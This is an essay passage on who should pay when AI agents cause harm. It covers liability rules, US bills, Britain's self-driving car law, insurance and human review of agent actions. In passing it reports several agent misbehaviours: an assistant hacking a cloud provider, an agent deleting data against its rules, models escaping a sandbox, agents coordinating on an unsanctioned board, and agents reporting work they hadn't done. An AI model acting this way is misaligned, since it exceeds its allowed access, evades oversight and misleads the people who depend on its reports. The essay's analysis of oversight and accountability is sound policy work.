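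Strict liability can also make a firm stop running an agent that does more good than harm. Suppose the agent repairs security holes in free software, and each task gives $4 of benefit to people who pay nothing. After the costs of the check and the accidents, society gains $2.50 per task, but the firm loses $1.50 and stops running the agent. Negligence gives the better result in this case. If the people who benefit are paying customers, the firm can raise its price, so the problem arises mostly when the firm can't charge for the benefits.

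A firm that has to pay $40,000 for every accident may prefer to hide them. If a victim has a one-in-four chance of discovering the firm's responsibility without its help, the firm expects to pay only $10,000 by keeping quiet. A fine for concealment, on top of damages, would have to exceed $120,000 to make owning up cheaper. A negligence rule weakens this temptation for careful firms but doesn't remove it, since each accident a firm reports is evidence that it could have foreseen the next one.

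The example has one firm, but a real agent usually has a separate developer and deployer. If the developer has to pay for accidents, it can charge the deployer $4 more per task, and the deployer will then stop using the agent for jobs worth only $3. This works less well with a flat monthly subscription, because extra tasks cost the deployer nothing. The developer also can't easily charge more to a deployer that leaves keys unsecured, unless it finds out.

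### Three proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns hacking, on 1 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced the bill and that it would create criminal and civil liability.

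The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law that requires an intentional break-in. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

Accounts differ on the rule for operators, those who put the agent to work. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to make users liable for reckless deployment. In 葉's account, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. Prosecutors would find such knowledge much harder to prove than recklessness, because an operator can take a foolish risk without knowing that the agent will attack anyone.

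Few would dispute that the largest developers knew of the risk, since several have disclosed that their own models broke into other organisations. A case against one of them would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. In civil court this is close to ordinary negligence, and the firm in the example could avoid liability by paying for its check. But Murphy also said that executives could go to prison. That is a severe penalty for someone who merely should have known better, so courts may want proof of something worse than an honest misjudgement about safeguards.

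Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, she described it as a discussion draft, a text that a legislator circulates for comment. Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. In the example, a developer covered by this rule would have to pay for the accidents that happen despite the check.

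The SAFE AI Act is also a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would remove the excuse that nobody at the company meant the agent to do it. But a careful company can still cause unintended harm, so the final wording would have to settle whether care is a defence. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which should make accidents harder to hide.

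| Proposal | Who could be liable | Would reasonable care be a defence? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Yes, for developers; operators must have been reckless or worse | Reported as introduced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | No | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act, liability part | Developers whose models act against third parties in unintended ways | Depends on the final wording | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

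None of these proposals is law, and they would cover different accidents. Hawley and Murphy are worried about agents that hack, as Alice's assistant did when it broke into a cloud provider to book her a class. Even then, the developer might escape liability by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. Their bill would probably not apply to the false murder tip in Philadelphia, which involved no hacking. Trahan described hers more broadly when she announced it, as a way to hold developers accountable for harms their agents cause.

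Her draft handles the careful developer better, but it concentrates on developers. A deployer who gives an agent far too much access may have been able to prevent the accident more cheaply than the developer. A fair version would let the developer recover some of the money from that deployer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model product liability bill with a similar approach. Developers, distributors and deployers could each have to pay the victim in full, and would then share the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. The bill would also cancel contracts in which a leading developer passes its liability to other businesses, and rule out the defence that a model "acted on its own".

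### Whom to protect

Legislators have also proposed moving responsibility away from particular parties. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue both developers and deployers over AI systems. But according to Stone's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer could be sued and was able to pay. The bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, also includes a section on "unconscionable" limits on liability, which could affect the low liability caps in many companies' terms of service.

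The RISE Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would instead give qualifying developers immunity from civil claims over errors made when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. The immunity would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Protecting developers makes sense if the professional can check the work, as the lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented cases could have. It makes less sense if a doctor cannot check a diagnosis, because the law would then make the doctor a moral crumple zone, blamed for an error they could not have caught.

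Pearson (2026) would shield end users from negligence claims, arguing that AI models are too complex and unpredictable for users to judge what care requires. That describes Alice well but PocketOS less well, since a software firm doesn't have to understand a neural network to know that it should keep a separate backup. A shield for all users of agents would excuse both.

Another possibility is to give developers immunity in exchange for audits and openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares this approach with liability for the harm agents do. The exchange might lead firms to disclose information they would otherwise conceal, but victims would have to bear their own losses unless someone else compensated them.

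### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration argues for relying on existing liability laws rather than new rules. Eastland reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think those laws would work better. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. At the end of September 2026, he also had AI executives sign a statement of safety commitments, which he called "morally binding", according to Roll Call.

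There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the Senate hearing that judges had always adapted old principles of liability to new situations. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes the common claim that an AI system's unpredictability makes causation impossible to prove. A court also knows what happened in the case it is deciding, while a legislature has to guess which kinds of accident will matter in five years.

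But Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. These views are consistent, because a flexible law can still let a careful company leave its victims to pay for the harm it causes.

Stanciuc quotes Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". That describes strict liability, but current American law usually requires the victim to prove carelessness or a defect. If Bessent meant it literally, he should support something like Trahan's draft. If he meant only that creators can be sued, his guarantee is much weaker, because a firm that expects to win in court has less reason to change its behavior.

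Negligence is also hard to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't show it when a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, so this overstates the problem, but someone who has lost $2,000 won't pay lawyers to read them. A witness warned the Senate in 2023 that existing law would work well in some respects but might penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation (testimony published by the Institute for Law & AI). The witness added that courts may respond slowly because they can deal only with the cases in front of them.

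Trump's approach depends on lawsuits that few victims can afford to bring and on precedents that courts mostly haven't set yet. Existing law will probably make some principals pay, but it gives the others little reason to expect that they will have to.

### The British rule for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out, before any accident, who will be responsible for the driving. The government plans to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

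A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car must have a company responsible for it, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity. The company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations.

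While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw its authorisation. The user still has to insure the car and keep it roadworthy. Under a separate law from 2018, the insurer pays an injured person first and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

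The car can ask the user to take over, but it must give a clear signal and enough time to respond. The user's immunity lasts until that time runs out. This rule would prevent a company from handing a distracted person the wheel a second before the crash and calling her the driver. (It would not have covered Rafaela Vasquez in Uber's car, even in Britain, because she was supervising a test vehicle that nobody had authorised as self-driving.)

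The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold information it should have provided. The company must nominate a person who may also be criminally liable. Separate inspectors investigate accidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame.

A general-purpose agent would be hard to authorise in the same way. Driving is one task, and decades of accident records show how well people do it. An agent may be asked to book a dentist appointment and then reorganise a company's payroll, and no careful and competent human does everything an agent might be asked to do. Responsibility is also harder to separate for an agent's mistake than for a car's, because a car is either driving itself or not, while an agent acts on instructions the user wrote and with access the deployer chose.

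The scheme would suit narrower services much better. A company could get authorisation for an agent that pays household bills of up to £500 to listed suppliers, and answer for every payment within those limits. The customer would answer for adding a fraudulent supplier to the list. A developer that wanted to sell a general-purpose agent would have to accept responsibility for every use, or list the uses it would not answer for, which would at least give customers a warning they could understand.

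Most American bills on agents have gone less far. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Under the bill, an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), roughly as a lawyer must put a client's interests first. The bill also provides for a registry of trusted agents. Marek could use a registry to find out which company stood behind the agent that cheated him, but a duty to look after Leah would not help him. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes another bill, which would set security standards for companies.

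### What insurers will cover

Insurance can solve the problem of firms too poor to pay. In the billing example, an insurer that set its premiums at the average cost of the accidents would charge $4 per task to a firm that used the check and $8 to one that didn't. A firm with $10,000 in the bank would then face the same costs as a rich one and would stop too. This works only if the law makes insurance compulsory, because a firm with little to lose has little reason to buy it.

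Insurers have been cautious about selling such cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer can add them to a business's general liability policy, which normally pays when the business injures someone or damages their property. Verisk defines generative AI as systems that learn from data and can create text, images or code, which would include the language model inside most agents.

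In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks. WR Berkley's wording could exclude claims involving almost any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

Insurers can cope with one very large claim more easily than with thousands of smaller ones at once. If 10,000 firms use the same model and an update makes it delete files, the firms may all claim in the same week. Car accidents are easier to insure because one driver's crash doesn't usually cause another's.

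Some firms do sell insurance for AI failures. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays for certain legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy may not cover a rare accident that testing predicted. If tests show that an agent will cause a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, and it does, it has performed as expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which started the same year, combines insurance for agents with a set of safety standards and an audit. An insurer could then act somewhat like an inspector, since it could lose money if the audit misses something.

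Developers' largest risks may be uninsurable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a second model bill, would impose strict liability on leading developers for catastrophic harm, treating their work as the law treats blasting with explosives. Its rationale is that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure such losses. That is probably true, but the developer may be unable to either, and a bankrupt company can't compensate victims. For harms of that size, liability has to deter companies beforehand, or governments have to rely on direct limits.

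### Approving every step

Several remedies are meant to give principals back some of the control they say they lack. The simplest is to have a person approve what the agent does, but people who approve many requests may stop reading them. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of its permission requests. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it does give them good reason to expect that the next request will be harmless too.

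Experience seems to change how people supervise agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems instead. That may be better supervision, but it wouldn't have saved PocketOS, which lost its data in nine seconds.

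Skill and time don't fully protect reviewers either. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The radiologists didn't also read the images without suggestions, so the figures don't show how well they would have done alone.

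Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make a flawed system look acceptable while shifting responsibility to frontline staff. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before using it.

If the judge in a negligence case accepts human approval as reasonable care, the firm in the billing example can avoid liability by spending 50 cents on a check, whether or not the reviewer catches anything. Under strict liability, the firm has to pay for the accidents she misses, so it would want to know how many she catches. If she caught fewer than one in 16, the firm would drop the check because it would cost more than it saved.

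People can still be useful reviewers. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But when the person alone was better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. A firm should therefore save approvals for decisions in which the reviewer knows something the agent doesn't, such as whether a customer really meant to close an account. It should also save them for acts that nobody can undo, so that the reviewer sees five requests a day instead of 300.

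### Limiting access and keeping records

A firm that limits what an agent can reach doesn't have to predict the agent's mistakes. If the agent in the billing example could move no more than $4,000, the average harm would fall from $8 to 80 cents per task, and the firm could run it profitably under strict liability without any check. Separate backups and delayed deletions also reduce the damage from mistakes nobody expected, whereas a rule in the agent's instructions works only if the agent obeys it.

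Limits also make the agent less useful, which is why principals often grant too much access. Anthropic has reported that running Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network, reduced its permission requests by 84% in internal use. Within these tighter limits, the agent could do more without asking. However, a sandbox doesn't help when a task requires the agent to act on the outside world, and OpenAI's models escaped theirs.

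The power to stop an agent is also a form of control. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a proposal to make developers of the most advanced systems keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Once a company with this ability knows about a week-long attack, it can't say the attack is beyond its control. In a faster accident, the company can use this ability only if someone or something notices the problem in time.

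Action logs help principals answer for an accident more than they help prevent one. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR investigators found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Without records, nobody could have given Hugging Face that account. But no person could have read that many messages as they appeared, so a firm that wants to use its logs for control needs software that raises an alarm. The records should also come from the systems the agent acts on, such as a bank's or cloud provider's, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done.

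### A name and the power to say no

Someone then has to act on the alarm, and British banking offers an example of making named people responsible. Since 2016, each senior manager at a British bank has had a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can penalise managers who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area.

In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts for weeks. The supplier that had built and run the system was another company in the same group. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. They fined him for failing to make sure the supplier was ready before the bank relied on its assurances, even though he hadn't caused the technical faults.

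This arrangement is fairer than Champagne and Tonkens's blank check because a manager who took reasonable steps isn't penalized. It also discourages a bank from naming a junior employee, since the regulator has to approve the most important appointments. A firm that uses AI agents could similarly name whoever has the authority to switch them off and the budget to make them safer, because naming the clerk who clicks "approve" would only make it easier to find someone to blame.

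Philosophers and campaigners have tried to describe the difference between these two people with the phrase "meaningful human control". It became common in debates about autonomous weapons in the 2010s, and nearly everyone could agree with it because few had defined it. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. People must also be able to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its actions.

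This definition doesn't require anyone to approve each act. A well-designed lift is under meaningful human control even though nobody supervises its journeys. A clerk who approves every change an agent makes, without understanding what the changes do, doesn't have that control. The definition is harder to apply to language models because it is hard to know in advance which reasons an agent will respond to. For example, the agent at PocketOS deleted the volume even though it had been given the right rules.

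A firm can test its reviewers more easily than it can test the agent's reasons. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether the screeners notice. A firm could plant 20 harmful changes among the thousands that a reviewer approves in a month. It could also count how often reviewers have stopped the agent and check what happened to the ones who did, because a reviewer whose manager complains whenever she delays a batch doesn't really have the power to say no.

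If the clerk catches 18 of the 20, her approval is a real check, and it may be fair to blame her for approving an obvious mistake. If she catches three, her employer has learned that her review stops few mistakes. It can give her fewer changes to review and more time, or take away the agent's power to close accounts. If it does neither and the agent closes the wrong account the next month, the employer can hardly say that the mistake was out of its control.
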